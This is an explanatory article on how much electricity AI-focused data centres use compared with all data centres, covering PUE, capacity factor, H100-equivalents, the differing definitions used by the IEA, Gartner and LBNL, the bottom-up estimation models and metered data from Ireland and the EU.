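# Electricity use of AI data centres compared with all data centres, and what it says about the growth of AI compute

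## How data centres turn electricity into computing

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies train and run most artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres. AI-focused data centres have large numbers of servers with specialised AI chips. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reported in April 2026 that data centres as a whole used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that AI-focused data centres used 50% more (Spencer and Singh, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*). World electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

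These growth rates are for electricity use, which can grow at a different rate from AI compute, the total arithmetic that AI chips can perform per second. If operators of AI sites used 50% more electricity because they installed 50% more of the same chips, compute also grew by 50%. If they installed newer chips that do more arithmetic per unit of electricity, compute grew by more than 50%. If they only used their existing chips more heavily, compute did not grow.

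Forecasters use this indirect method because companies seldom publish chip counts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, bases its *AI Chip Sales* database largely on estimates from revenue, prices and press reports. By contrast, forecasters can see buildings, cooling units and substations in satellite images, and local authorities often publish the permits for backup generators.

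### Watts and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. Its unit, the watt (W), is one joule per second. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Electricity consumption is power added up over time, so a 1 kW heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh.

A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt drawn all year comes to 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. Spencer and Singh put the consumption of all data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh, which, divided by 8.76, gives an average draw of about 55 GW. The whole world used 28,600 TWh of electricity that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

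Average power and peak power are easy to mix up. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* converts to an average of 1 GW. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the city's peak at roughly 1.7 GW. Engineers have to size the grid for that peak, which the annual total doesn't show. Data centres have the same gap. The figure in a headline about a "1 GW data centre" is normally its power capacity, the most it can draw at one moment, whereas the IEA's 17% and 50% refer to consumption over a year.

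### Parts of a data centre

Servers, the computers that process and store data, use about 60% of the electricity in modern data centres on average, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Conventional servers use general-purpose processors (CPUs). Accelerated servers also have accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Separate storage systems use about 5%, and the switches and routers that connect the machines use up to 5%. Together these make up the information technology (IT) equipment.

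Cooling uses most of the rest. Its share of a site's consumption ranges from about 7% at efficient hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that companies such as Google and Microsoft run, to over 30% at less efficient enterprise data centres, which firms run for their own use. Data centres also have transformers, backup generators and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running when the grid fails.

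AI servers draw more power in a given space than other servers. Operators mount servers in racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. Spencer and Singh compare generations of Nvidia's AI racks. In 2020, a rack held 32 chips of about 400 W each and drew around 13 kW, while a Blackwell rack holds 72 chips of 1,000 W each and draws 130 kW. Such racks are still the exception. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), a survey of operators, found that the most common typical power per rack was still 4 to 5 kW, and that 76% of facilities had no rack at 30 kW or above.

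### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large site at medium voltage, such as 35,000 volts. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) describes a typical path from there. A transformer steps the voltage down to 415 or 480 volts of alternating current, which passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Distribution units and overhead conductors then carry it to the racks, where each server power supply takes in about 240 volts, converts it to direct current at 400 volts, and steps that down to around 50. A final converter beside the GPU lowers it to about 1 volt. Some sites also have their own gas turbines, often because a grid connection would take too long.

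The final drop in voltage comes late because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, and the heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current. A 1,000 W chip takes about 1,000 amperes at 1 volt but 21 amperes at 48 volts, so the same stretch of copper would waste some 2,300 times as much power at 1 volt. For the same reason, designers of the densest AI sites want to distribute direct current at 800 volts inside the building. NVIDIA promotes this arrangement, which needs fewer conversion steps and much less copper.

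Electricity switches the transistors in a chip, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. In a modern AI site, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a water loop. Chillers or cooling towers outside release the heat into the air. The site therefore uses more electricity than the computing itself, because cooling takes power and the converters lose some.

Epoch AI has calculated this overhead for a site at peak operation. For every watt that goes to the GPUs, the servers as a whole need 1.53 watts, because they also contain CPUs, memory and internal links. Network switches and other IT equipment between the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and conversion losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for each watt that goes to the GPUs, which get about 41% of its power. In a 100 MW data centre, that means about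 71 MW for IT equipment, including 41 MW for the GPUs, enough for about 41,000 chips of 1,000 W. The factors come mostly from Nvidia's specifications for one type of system, and real sites will vary, partly because air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ twofold in efficiency.

### Power usage effectiveness and capacity factor

The industry's usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which an industry group, The Green Grid, introduced in 2007. It is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its IT equipment alone. For all the world's data centres in 2025, Spencer and Singh's figures give:

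PUE = 485 TWh / 352 TWh = 1.38

Data centres used 1.38 kWh of electricity in total for each kilowatt-hour of computing, so 0.38 kWh was overhead. A site with no overhead would have a ratio of 1. The same data show ratios of 1.13 for hyperscale sites and 1.89 for enterprise ones.

Donnellan and colleagues report a noticeably worse average of 1.52 for 2026. The two figures are compatible because the survey average gives an old server room as much weight as a giant new campus, while the IEA's ratio gives more weight to large users. This makes the IEA's ratio better for estimating total electricity use. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) notes that the many older facilities keep the survey average high even as new ones routinely report 1.3 or lower. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 is a peak PUE, the ratio of the site's power capacity to that of its IT equipment.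 It tends to be slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling needs the most power on hot days.

A lower PUE leaves more of a site's electricity for computing. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts the overhead by two-thirds and total electricity use by a quarter, with the same servers doing the same work. But PUE covers only the overhead. A hall full of idling servers can have an excellent PUE because the electricity they waste counts as IT use.

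Capacity factor is the average power a site draws divided by its power capacity. Spencer and Singh put the world's installed capacity in 2025 at 114 GW, including cooling and other auxiliary equipment, so:

Capacity factor = 485 TWh / (114 GW × 8.76 TWh per GW) = 0.49

(The IEA's table lists 48%; the difference is due to rounding.) Data centres therefore draw, on average, about half the power their equipment could. Servers are idle or lightly loaded part of the time, and even a busy server may draw less than the rating on its label.

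Large AI sites seem to run closer to their limit than data centres as a whole, typically at 60–80% of capacity according to Epoch AI. The comparison is loose, because the IEA adds up the ratings of installed equipment while Epoch AI estimates the capacity of whole sites. At the all-sites figure of 48%, a gigawatt of capacity uses 4.2 TWh a year; at 60–80%, it uses 5.3–7.0 TWh. Applying the all-sites figure to AI data centres would therefore underestimate their consumption by 20–40%.

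Capacity factor is also one reason electricity use and installed compute can grow at different rates. Operators who keep the same chips busier use more electricity without installing any more compute.

### Measuring AI compute

AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers. One multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, and the usual measure of a chip's speed is how many it can do per second. That speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Developers now often use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. At that precision, Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ (roughly two quadrillion) operations per second.

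Because such numbers are hard to picture, Epoch AI uses the H100 as a unit:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists double the speed used here, but that figure applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips many of the zeros. Most AI work does not use such calculations, so Epoch AI halves the figure.

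An H100-equivalent is a unit of theoretical peak performance. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, though it considers operations per second the most useful one. GPUs perform below their peak because they alternate between bursts of calculation and pauses to exchange data. Their utilisation is the average share of peak performance they achieve over time.

Installed compute is a rate, like power in watts. The work done is a total, like energy in watt-hours:

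Operations done = peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

People also use the word "compute" for the total number of operations that went into training one model. This is an amount of work done, and only a small part of all the computing work. For example, *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on the equivalent of some 100,000 H100s. At peak speed, those chips would do 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second and finish in 29 days. At an illustrative utilisation of 40%, they would take 73 days. Twice as many chips would halve the time without changing the total number of operations.

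Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. This does not measure growth in the world's stock of AI compute, because a developer can reach a bigger total by training for longer or by giving one run a larger share of its existing chips. Final training runs are a modest part of AI computing. Ostrovsky points out that companies use many times as many operations on experiments and abandoned models. Running finished models for users, called inference, takes further computing.

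### Growth factors and doubling times

A rise of 50% in a year is an annual growth factor of 1.5. If it continued, the quantity would be 2.25 times as large after two years and 7.6 times as large after five. The doubling time follows from the growth factor:

Doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln (growth factor)

For a factor of 1.5 this gives 0.693 / 0.405 = 1.7 years, or about 20 months. At 17% a year a quantity takes 4.4 years to double, and at 3% more than 23. The formula also works in reverse. Since mid-2024 the record for the power capacity of a single AI data centre's IT equipment has doubled every ten months, by the reckoning in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ten months to double means a growth factor of 2.3 a year. (That is the record for one site, and the total for all sites need not grow at the same pace.)

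Between 2024 and 2025, the IEA's estimate of world data-centre electricity use grew by a factor of 1.17. Average PUE fell from 1.41 to 1.38, so the share of that electricity reaching the IT equipment grew by a factor of about 1.02. Multiplying the two factors gives the growth in electricity supplied to the IT equipment, which was 1.19, slightly more than the growth in total use. This figure doesn't include any change in the chips themselves.

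## What counts as AI electricity use

Most statistical systems do not measure AI data centres separately, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026), which therefore uses the electricity consumed by accelerated servers as a proxy. Other forecasters use different proxies, so two estimates of AI electricity use for the same year can differ by half or more, even when they assume the same number of machines.

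### Four measures

The IEA's 50% growth figure refers to AI-focused data centres. Such a site's consumption includes its accelerated servers, any conventional servers beside them, storage, network switches, cooling and power conversion losses. Spencer and Singh say the site must have "large numbers" of accelerated servers but set no threshold. It is doubtful, though, that the IEA added up the consumption of whole sites, and it may well have started from accelerated servers and added a share of the overhead. Its model sorts data centres into enterprise, hyperscale, and colocation and service provider sites (which rent out space or machines), with no category for AI, and its chart of AI-focused consumption labels the categories as server types.

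A year earlier, the IEA used a narrower measure. In its *Energy and AI* (2025), accelerated servers account for 24% of the electricity that servers used in 2024 and 15% of all data-centre consumption, or about 62 of 415 TWh. This measure includes the CPUs and memory inside each accelerated server, but excludes cooling, separate storage and network equipment, and conventional servers.

The business research firm Gartner (2026) divides data-centre consumption into conventional servers, "AI-optimised" servers, and cooling and other infrastructure. It puts the AI-optimised servers at 95 TWh in 2025, excluding cooling. Storage and networking are not listed separately, and presumably belong with the other infrastructure. Gartner publishes no definition of "AI-optimised" with the figures, but the term seems to mean much the same as the IEA's "accelerated", since the two organisations' figures for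 conventional servers are similar. Gartner's growth rates imply that these servers used about 191 TWh in 2024, and the IEA's percentages imply 197 TWh.

The broadest measure is the electricity used by AI workloads, wherever they run. It would include a conventional server that runs a small AI model and exclude an accelerator that runs a climate simulation. According to the IEA, nobody can compile this measure properly because there are no comprehensive data on workloads, colocation operators often cannot see what their customers run, and some definitions of AI leave out older techniques. Researchers have to assume AI's share instead. For example, *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects consumption firm by firm, using expansion rates of 15%, 25% and 35% and a projected share of AI-intensive workloads for each firm, so an error in that share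 directly affects the result.

| Measure | Cooling and losses | Networking and storage | Separate CPU servers | Electricity consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres (Spencer and Singh) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if on site | About 150 TWh in 2025 (implied) |
| Accelerated servers (IEA) | No | No | No | About 62 TWh in 2024 |
| AI-optimised servers (Gartner) | No | Apparently not | Apparently not | 95 TWh in 2025 |
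| AI workloads | Varies by study | Varies by study | Yes, for AI work | No agreed figure |

### The gap between 95 and 150 TWh

The IEA has not published a 2025 figure for AI-focused data centres, but its projection implies one. Spencer and Singh expect these sites to use around 465 TWh in 2030, "more than threefold" their use in 2025. That puts 2025 use below about 155 TWh. A reasonable estimate is 150 TWh, which is 55 TWh more than Gartner's figure of 95 TWh.

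Cooling and other equipment could account for nearly all of this. In Gartner's split, AI-optimised servers used 33% of server electricity in 2025. If they also account for 33% of the 159 TWh used by cooling and other infrastructure, that adds 52 TWh and brings their total to 147 TWh. The same calculation for later years gives the last row below.

| Gartner's split (TWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
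| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 |
| AI-optimised servers | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 |
| All data centres | 447 | 565 | 702 |
| AI-optimised servers with a proportional share of infrastructure (derived) | 147 | 267 | 395 |

A proportional share is probably too high, though, because many accelerated servers are in hyperscale sites, where overhead is low. Multiplying the 95 TWh by Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for network switches and other IT equipment, and by the IEA's average hyperscale PUE of 1.13, gives only 122 TWh. That would leave about 28 TWh unexplained. Part of it could come from the IEA's higher total for all data centres (485 TWh against 447 TWh), and part from conventional servers at AI-focused sites.

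The IEA's "AI-focused data centres" are most likely accelerated servers plus a proportional share of the overhead. Accelerated servers used 24% of server electricity in 2024. If they also accounted for 24% of the overhead, they used about 100 of the 415 TWh total. Growth of 50% in 2025 brings that to 150 TWh, the same as the figure implied by the 2030 projection. The IEA does not describe allocating overhead this way, and a true count of sites could give the same number by chance.

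### What each definition does to the growth rate

In the Base Case of its 2025 report, the central one of four projections, the IEA projected that electricity use would grow by 30% a year from 2024 to 2030 for accelerated servers and by 9% a year for conventional servers. Gartner puts growth for AI-optimised servers at 84% in both 2025 and 2026 and 48% in 2027, compared with about 1%, 1% and 2% for conventional servers.

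Much of the difference between 30% and 84% arises because the two growth rates cover different periods. The IEA's rate is an average over six years, and both organisations expect growth to slow. An earlier forecast by Gartner (2025) had the electricity use of AI-optimised servers rising from 93 TWh in 2025 to 432 TWh in 2030, or 36% a year, which is close to the IEA's 30%.

For 2025 alone, Gartner and the IEA still disagree, with growth of 84% and 50% respectively. Cooling cannot explain the gap, because Gartner's growth would still be 79% if a proportional share of infrastructure were included in both years. The difference comes mostly from the estimates for 2024. Dividing Gartner's 95 TWh for 2025 by its growth factor gives 52 TWh for 2024, compared with the IEA's 62 TWh. A forecaster who assumes fewer AI servers in 2024 will calculate faster growth in 2025, even if the forecasters agree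 on the level reached by the end of the year.

Including conventional servers can lower the measured growth rate much more than including cooling does. Suppose that a quarter of the server electricity at a group of AI sites goes to conventional servers, whose use grows by 1%, and the rest goes to accelerated servers, whose use grows by 84%. The group's server electricity use then grows by 63%. A definition based on sites will therefore understate the growth in accelerators' electricity use whenever it includes many conventional servers.

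The annual growth rates of 9% and 1% for conventional servers look like a real difference in forecasts. The two organisations start from almost the same consumption in 2024, but growth of 9% a year would bring it to about 255 TWh in 2027, compared with Gartner's 200 TWh. This difference affects estimates of AI's share of total data-centre growth, because the more slowly conventional servers' consumption grows, the more of the total growth must come from AI.

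### Hard cases

A cloud site with a few halls of GPUs might use 600 GWh a year, with 300 for conventional servers, 100 for GPU servers and 200 for everything else, treated here as overhead. Counting only accelerated servers gives 100 GWh of AI electricity use, or 150 with a proportional share of the overhead. Counting only AI-focused sites gives either 0 or 600, depending on how the site is classified. Size alone isn't enough to classify it. The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* describes conventional data centres of around 10–25 MW and hyperscale, AI-focused ones of 100 MW or more, but this mostly conventional site would have a capacity of well over 100 MW at the usual capacity factor. If the operator doubled the consumption of its GPU servers, the overhead grew in proportion to total server use, and a statistician moved the site into the AI category, the AI total would rise by 750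 GWh, of which only 100 would be additional electricity for GPU servers.

**CPU servers that run tools for AI agents.** An agent is an AI system that breaks a goal into steps and calls on other software to carry them out. The AI model runs on accelerators, but a database search or a test of new code usually runs on a conventional server. Both server-based measures exclude that server. A site-based measure includes it only if it is in an AI-focused data centre, and a workload measure includes it anywhere. The amounts could be large. If agents were responsible for a tenth of the electricity that Gartner assigns to conventional servers (an invented share, for scale), that would be 19 TWh, equal to a fifth of the AI-optimised total. Leaving these servers out does not distort estimates of AI compute, because they contain no AI chips.

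Social networks and online shops use machine learning to choose which adverts, posts and products to show. This counts as AI only if the analyst's definition includes such older uses. Scientific simulation is not AI, although the IEA notes that it also runs on accelerated servers. Server-based measures include all of these machines. They are therefore better suited to measuring installed compute than to estimating AI's own electricity use, since an owner can often move an accelerator from ranking adverts to training a language model without buying anything.

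The IEA's *Energy and AI* counts cryptocurrency separately from data centres, at around 125 TWh in 2023 against 360 TWh for data centres. Bitcoin mining machines can do only one kind of calculation, so a miner who switches to AI keeps the grid connection but replaces the machines with AI accelerators. The site's consumption is then included in the data-centre total and in every measure of AI electricity, even if the site draws no more from the grid than before. If a tenth of that 125 TWh moved across in one year, it would add 12.5 TWh to data-centre consumption, equal to 18% of the growth that the IEA estimates for 2025, without changing world electricity demand. AI compute would still grow because of the new accelerators.

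### The closest measure to AI compute

Of the four measures, electricity use by accelerated servers follows AI compute most closely. It covers the machines that hold the AI chips and leaves out nearly everything else, so it doesn't change when cooling improves or when different sites are called "AI-focused". The match is imperfect because, by Epoch AI's factors, only about 65% of an AI server's power at peak goes to its GPUs. It also doesn't capture changes in the chips' efficiency or in how hard their owners run them.

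The workload measure would be the right one for estimating how much electricity society uses for AI, but the data for it don't exist. Grid planners need to know how much electricity whole sites use, because power stations have to supply the cooling too.

If the reading above is correct, the IEA's 50% growth figure is still a guide to accelerated servers, because a proportional share of the overhead grows at the same rate as the servers unless the ratio between them changes. Average PUE fell by about 2% in 2025, so 50% growth with overhead corresponds to about 53% for the servers alone. If the IEA instead counted whole sites, the correction could be larger, depending on how many conventional servers those sites contain.

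### When the definition changes between reports

The IEA's 2025 report gives a figure of 62 TWh for AI electricity use in 2024, which leaves out cooling and other equipment, while its 2026 report gives 150 TWh for 2025, which includes them. Comparing the two figures therefore overstates growth, giving 142% in a year instead of the IEA's own figure of 50%.

The wider definition also explains why the 2026 report projects more AI electricity use in 2030. Growth of 30% a year, as in the 2025 report, would take accelerated servers from 62 TWh to about 300 TWh in 2030, while the 2026 report projects 465 TWh for AI. The projection for all data centres hardly changed, from 945 TWh to about 950 TWh. At the growth rates in the 2025 report, accelerated servers would use about 48% of server electricity in 2030, and 48% of 945 TWh is around 450 TWh, close to the 2026 figure. The IEA seems to have left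 its outlook for AI almost unchanged and counted more of data centres' electricity as AI use.

The IEA has also changed its labels. In 2025 it forecast that demand from "AI-optimised data centres" would more than quadruple by 2030, and in 2026 that consumption by "AI-focused data centres" would triple. The multiple is smaller because the second forecast starts a year later, not because the IEA expects less growth. Growth of 30% a year from 2024 to 2030 is a factor of 4.8. Growth in 2025 accounts for a factor of 1.5, which leaves 3.2 for the remaining five years. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also mentions "AI factories", cutting-edge sites designed specifically for AI. Their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of at least a doubling each year, but this figure measures power capacity and covers only the newest sites.

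Journalists can change a definition by accident. *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026), a Tom's Hardware article on Gartner's forecast, puts the 2026 electricity use of "dedicated AI data centers" in the United States at 68 TWh, a third of the country's data-centre total. Gartner's AI-optimised servers account for a similar share of data-centre electricity worldwide, 31%, so the 68 TWh very probably covers only the servers. Adding cooling and other infrastructure at Gartner's worldwide ratio would bring it to about 104 TWh.

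## Estimating the electricity consumed

Utilities know how much electricity each customer uses, but their records seldom show which customers are data centres, and many server rooms share a meter with the offices around them. The IEA therefore calculates consumption from the equipment that data-centre owners buy. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, developed the method over the past two decades.

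It is a "bottom-up" method, which adds up the electricity use of individual machines. LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) compares it with two alternatives. A "top-down" estimate starts from totals that operators or governments have measured, such as data traffic, and works back to electricity use. An extrapolation applies a growth rate to someone else's estimate for one year, so an error in that estimate affects every later year. LBNL prefers to count equipment partly because electricity use no longer follows data traffic closely. David Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, recalls reviewing 258 estimates published between 2007 and 2021 and finding only two reliable sources, one of which was LBNL.

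### From shipments to terawatt-hours

Spencer and Singh describe the IEA's version of the model in an annex. It starts with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. The modellers assume that each server runs for a fixed lifetime and that its owner then retires it:

Stock = last year's stock + this year's shipments − shipments from one lifetime ago

LBNL's 2024 report assumed the same lifetime for all servers, rising from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 in 2023. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), LBNL's latest update of the model, uses 5 years for accelerated servers. The formula gives the stock at the end of the year, when some of the newest machines have been running for only a few weeks. LBNL allows for this when it calculates the year's electricity use.

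The second step is to estimate the average power of a server:

Average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

The formula assumes that a server's power rises in a straight line from its idle power, when it does no work, to its maximum, when it is fully used. For example, LBNL puts the maximum power of a typical conventional server with two processors at 600 W in 2023, and its idle power at 36% of that, or 216 W. At 50% utilisation, about the level LBNL assumes for hyperscale sites, the server averages 408 W. At 20%, which is closer to LBNL's assumption for a company's own server room, it averages 293 W. The server therefore does 40% as much work at 20% utilisation as at 50%, but uses 72% as much electricity.

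The modellers multiply the average power by the number of servers and the 8,760 hours in a year to get the servers' electricity consumption. They then add storage and network equipment. They derive the number of storage drives from shipments of hard disks, and the amount of network equipment from the number of ports on the servers. For the specialised fast switches that link AI chips, they use the number of accelerated servers alone. They assume that network equipment runs at full utilisation all year.

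Finally, they multiply the IT equipment's consumption at each type of site by a PUE for that type and add up the results. Spencer and Singh's figures for 2025 show how much this step adds to the estimate.

| Type of data centre | IT equipment (TWh) | PUE | Total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 177 | 1.13 | 200 |
| Colocation and service provider | 114 | 1.49 | 170 |
| Enterprise | 61 | 1.89 | 115 |
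| All | 352 | 1.38 | 485 |

Enterprise sites use about a third as much electricity for IT equipment as hyperscale sites, but more than twice as much for overhead (54 TWh against 23 TWh). The IEA does this calculation region by region, using a higher PUE where the climate is hotter. It divides the world's equipment among regions mainly by using a market research firm's regional sales figures. For smaller areas, it also considers data-centre revenues, construction projects and how digitalised each economy is.

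### One server and a million servers

Nvidia's server with eight H100 chips has a rated power of 10.2 kW. This is roughly what it would draw if every component reached its limit at the same moment, which rarely if ever happens. LBNL assumes that the server draws 70% of its rating (7.14 kW) when it is working and 20% (2.04 kW) when it is idle. If it trains AI models and has a utilisation of 80%, then:

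Average power = (7.14 − 2.04) × 0.8 + 2.04 = 6.12 kW

Electricity consumption = 6.12 kW × 8,760 hours = 53,600 kWh a year

An identical server that runs finished models for users might have a utilisation of only 20%, because its owner needs enough machines for the busiest hour of the day. It would average 3.06 kW and use 26,800 kWh a year, half as much electricity as the other server, while doing a quarter as much work.

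Smith and colleagues estimate that training took about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in 2024, which puts average utilisation at around 40%. At that level, the H100 server averages 4.08 kW and uses 35,700 kWh a year. A fleet of one million, with eight million chips, would use 35.7 TWh. Adding 14% for network and other IT equipment, as Epoch AI does, and multiplying by the hyperscale PUE gives the consumption of the whole sites:

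35.7 TWh × 1.14 × 1.13 = 46 TWh

That is nearly a tenth of the electricity that all data centres used in 2025. Multiplying the rated power by the hours in the year would give 89 TWh for the servers alone, two and a half times the model's figure.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for this fleet. The effect of server lifetime depends on when the owners bought them. Here they bought 76,000 servers in the first year and 50% more each year after that, for a total of a million after five years. For simplicity, all the servers in the stock run for the whole year.

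| Assumption | Electricity consumption (TWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: utilisation 40%, idle power 20% of rating, lifetime 5 years | 46 | – |
| Utilisation 20% | 35 | −25% |
| Utilisation 80% | 69 | +50% |
| Idle power 30% of rating | 53 | +15% |
| Idle power 50% of rating | 67 | +45% |
| Lifetime 4 years | 43 | −8% |
| Lifetime 3 years | 37 | −19% |

Utilisation affects the estimate most, followed by idle power. Server lifetime matters less because purchases are growing so fast that the oldest servers are a small part of the fleet. If the owners had bought the same number every year, cutting the lifetime from five years to four would have reduced consumption by 20%.

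These ranges are wide because there is little evidence. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured idle power at 18% of the rating on one H100 server, and a hardware architect at a large chip company told LBNL that 20% was about right. Other industry experts thought idle power could reach 50% at sites that serve users, because operators change the settings to keep servers ready to respond quickly. Smith and colleagues cite reports of AI chips that lasted only one to three years and of others still in use after more than five. LBNL's 2024 report assumed 40% utilisation for servers that run finished models. The 2026 update assumes utilisation will reach only 20% by 2030, after several experts said the earlier figure was too high. LBNL still has no measurements to confirm either number.

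Smith and colleagues tested the full model in a similar way, using US data-centre consumption in 2030. For servers that run finished models, they raised idle power from 20% to 30% of the rating and utilisation from 20% to 30%. Together these changes increased total consumption by 21%. Shipping 15% fewer AI chips reduced it by 11%, and a lifetime of four years instead of five reduced it by 9%. Setting every uncertain input to its lowest or highest value gave a range from 20% below the central estimate to 30% above it. In percentage terms, the uncertainty about AI consumption alone is larger, because the tests changed only the AI servers, which account for 55% of the central total.

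The 21% increase involved no additional chips, so two estimates of electricity use can differ by about a fifth even if they assume the same amount of AI compute.

Such errors affect growth rates less than totals. If idle power is really 30% of the rating every year, a model that assumes 20% will underestimate consumption by about the same proportion each year, so its growth rate will still be roughly right. The growth rate can be wrong if an assumption becomes less accurate over time. In the 2024 version of the model, LBNL kept the utilisation and idle power of AI servers constant. If operators had raised utilisation from 20% to 30% in one year, each server would have used 17% more electricity, and the model's estimate would not have included the increase.

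With these assumptions held constant, the modelled electricity use of AI servers grows almost entirely because owners buy more servers or servers with a higher rated power. The IEA uses LBNL's assumptions, so its 50% growth figure for AI-focused data centres is probably in large part an estimate of server purchases converted into electricity. Using that figure to infer growth in AI chips partly reverses the same calculation.

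### Weak inputs

Shipment figures are the most important data and the hardest to check. The IEA and LBNL get them from market research firms, mainly International Data Corporation (IDC) and Omdia, which sell them. According to Smith and colleagues, analysts collect information from server manufacturers, chip factories and memory suppliers, estimate the revenue from each type of chip, and divide it by an estimated average price. This is especially difficult for chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use, because the manufacturers usually report revenue from custom chips as one total and the companies rarely say how many they have installed.

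The figures also change a lot between editions. IDC has cut its forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, but has raised its revenue forecasts substantially. Buyers are moving to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips, so lower shipments do not necessarily mean less electricity use. IDC also reduced its figures for GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024, which is partly why Smith and colleagues slightly lowered their estimates of past US consumption.

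Even the IEA's estimate for 2025 probably depends partly on forecasts. Spencer and Singh's main source is a set of IDC shipment projections from 2024, which they check against newer data from Omdia and others. They note that consumption in 2025 grew in line with the IEA's earlier projections, but this is only weak evidence for the model, because the estimate and the projections share a method and probably much of their data.

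A second weakness is that the IEA applies American operating assumptions to the whole world. It takes server lifetimes, power and utilisation from LBNL's 2024 report, but 54% of the consumption in its 2025 estimate is outside the United States. If AI servers in China are idle more often than American ones, the IEA's figure for China is too high. The assumptions may also be out of date. In June 2026, two months after the IEA's report came out, LBNL lowered its utilisation figure for servers that run finished models. Reducing utilisation from 40% to 20% cuts such a server's electricity use by 25%, so the IEA may be overestimating how much electricity AI uses, though the effect on growth would be much smaller.

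The gap between rated and actual power is better documented. LBNL used measurements of nine AI training jobs on H100 servers. One server averaged 4.6 kW (45% of its rating) while training a small image-recognition model and 7.8 kW (76%) while training a language model. LBNL estimated that the most intensive jobs draw 78% of rated power, but chose 70% to allow for a mixture of work. The measurements don't cover newer systems, which make up a growing share of the stock.

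LBNL has badly overestimated server power before. In a 2016 report, it assumed that the power of the largest conventional servers would keep growing by 7% a year, which gave 20 kW for 2020. The 2024 report uses 10 kW, in line with the most powerful servers then on sale.

Other estimates suggest that the total is reasonable. For US data centres in 2024, the IEA estimates 183 TWh, LBNL estimates 192 TWh, and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, gives a range of 177–192 TWh. Mytton notes that estimates used to differ far more. The IEA and LBNL share a method, so their agreement is weak evidence, but EPRI starts from data-centre construction projects and makes its own assumptions about how fully operators use them. Even if the totals are right, the split between AI and other computing could be wrong.

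### Metered consumption in Ireland

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Ireland, where the Central Statistics Office (CSO) compiles the consumption of data centres from electricity meters. Data centres used 7,663 GWh in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, while other customers used 2% more. Data centres' share of all metered electricity in the country was 23% in 2025, up from 5% in 2015.

These figures come from meter readings, so they do not depend on assumptions about utilisation or idle power. The CSO can also follow changes within the year. Consumption was 12% higher than a year earlier in the second quarter of 2025 and 9% higher in the fourth.

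The CSO still has to identify the data centres itself, because the meter records don't classify customers. It searches for the names of known operators, consults industry reports and websites, and checks what the largest electricity users do. This should find most large sites, but it will tend to miss server rooms inside other companies' buildings. Such enterprise sites account for almost a quarter of world data-centre consumption in the IEA's model. The CSO does not separate AI from other computing, and could not do so from meter readings alone.

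Ireland's metered consumption is also too small to test the IEA's world total. Spencer and Singh give a figure of 72 TWh for Europe in 2025 but none for Ireland, whose consumption would be about 11% of the European figure.

### Mandatory reporting in Europe and the United States

The European Union collects data from many more sites. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report every year to a European database. Operators report each site's total energy use and the part that goes to IT equipment, so PUE can be calculated from actual consumption. They do not have to report the energy used for AI separately. Only aggregated figures are public, so outside researchers cannot sort the sites into AI-focused and conventional ones.

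The United States, which accounts for almost half of world data-centre consumption in the IEA's estimate, has no comparable statistics yet. In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) made its first attempt to survey part of the sector, an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, but it stopped after two companies sued, according to Laila Kearney of Reuters.

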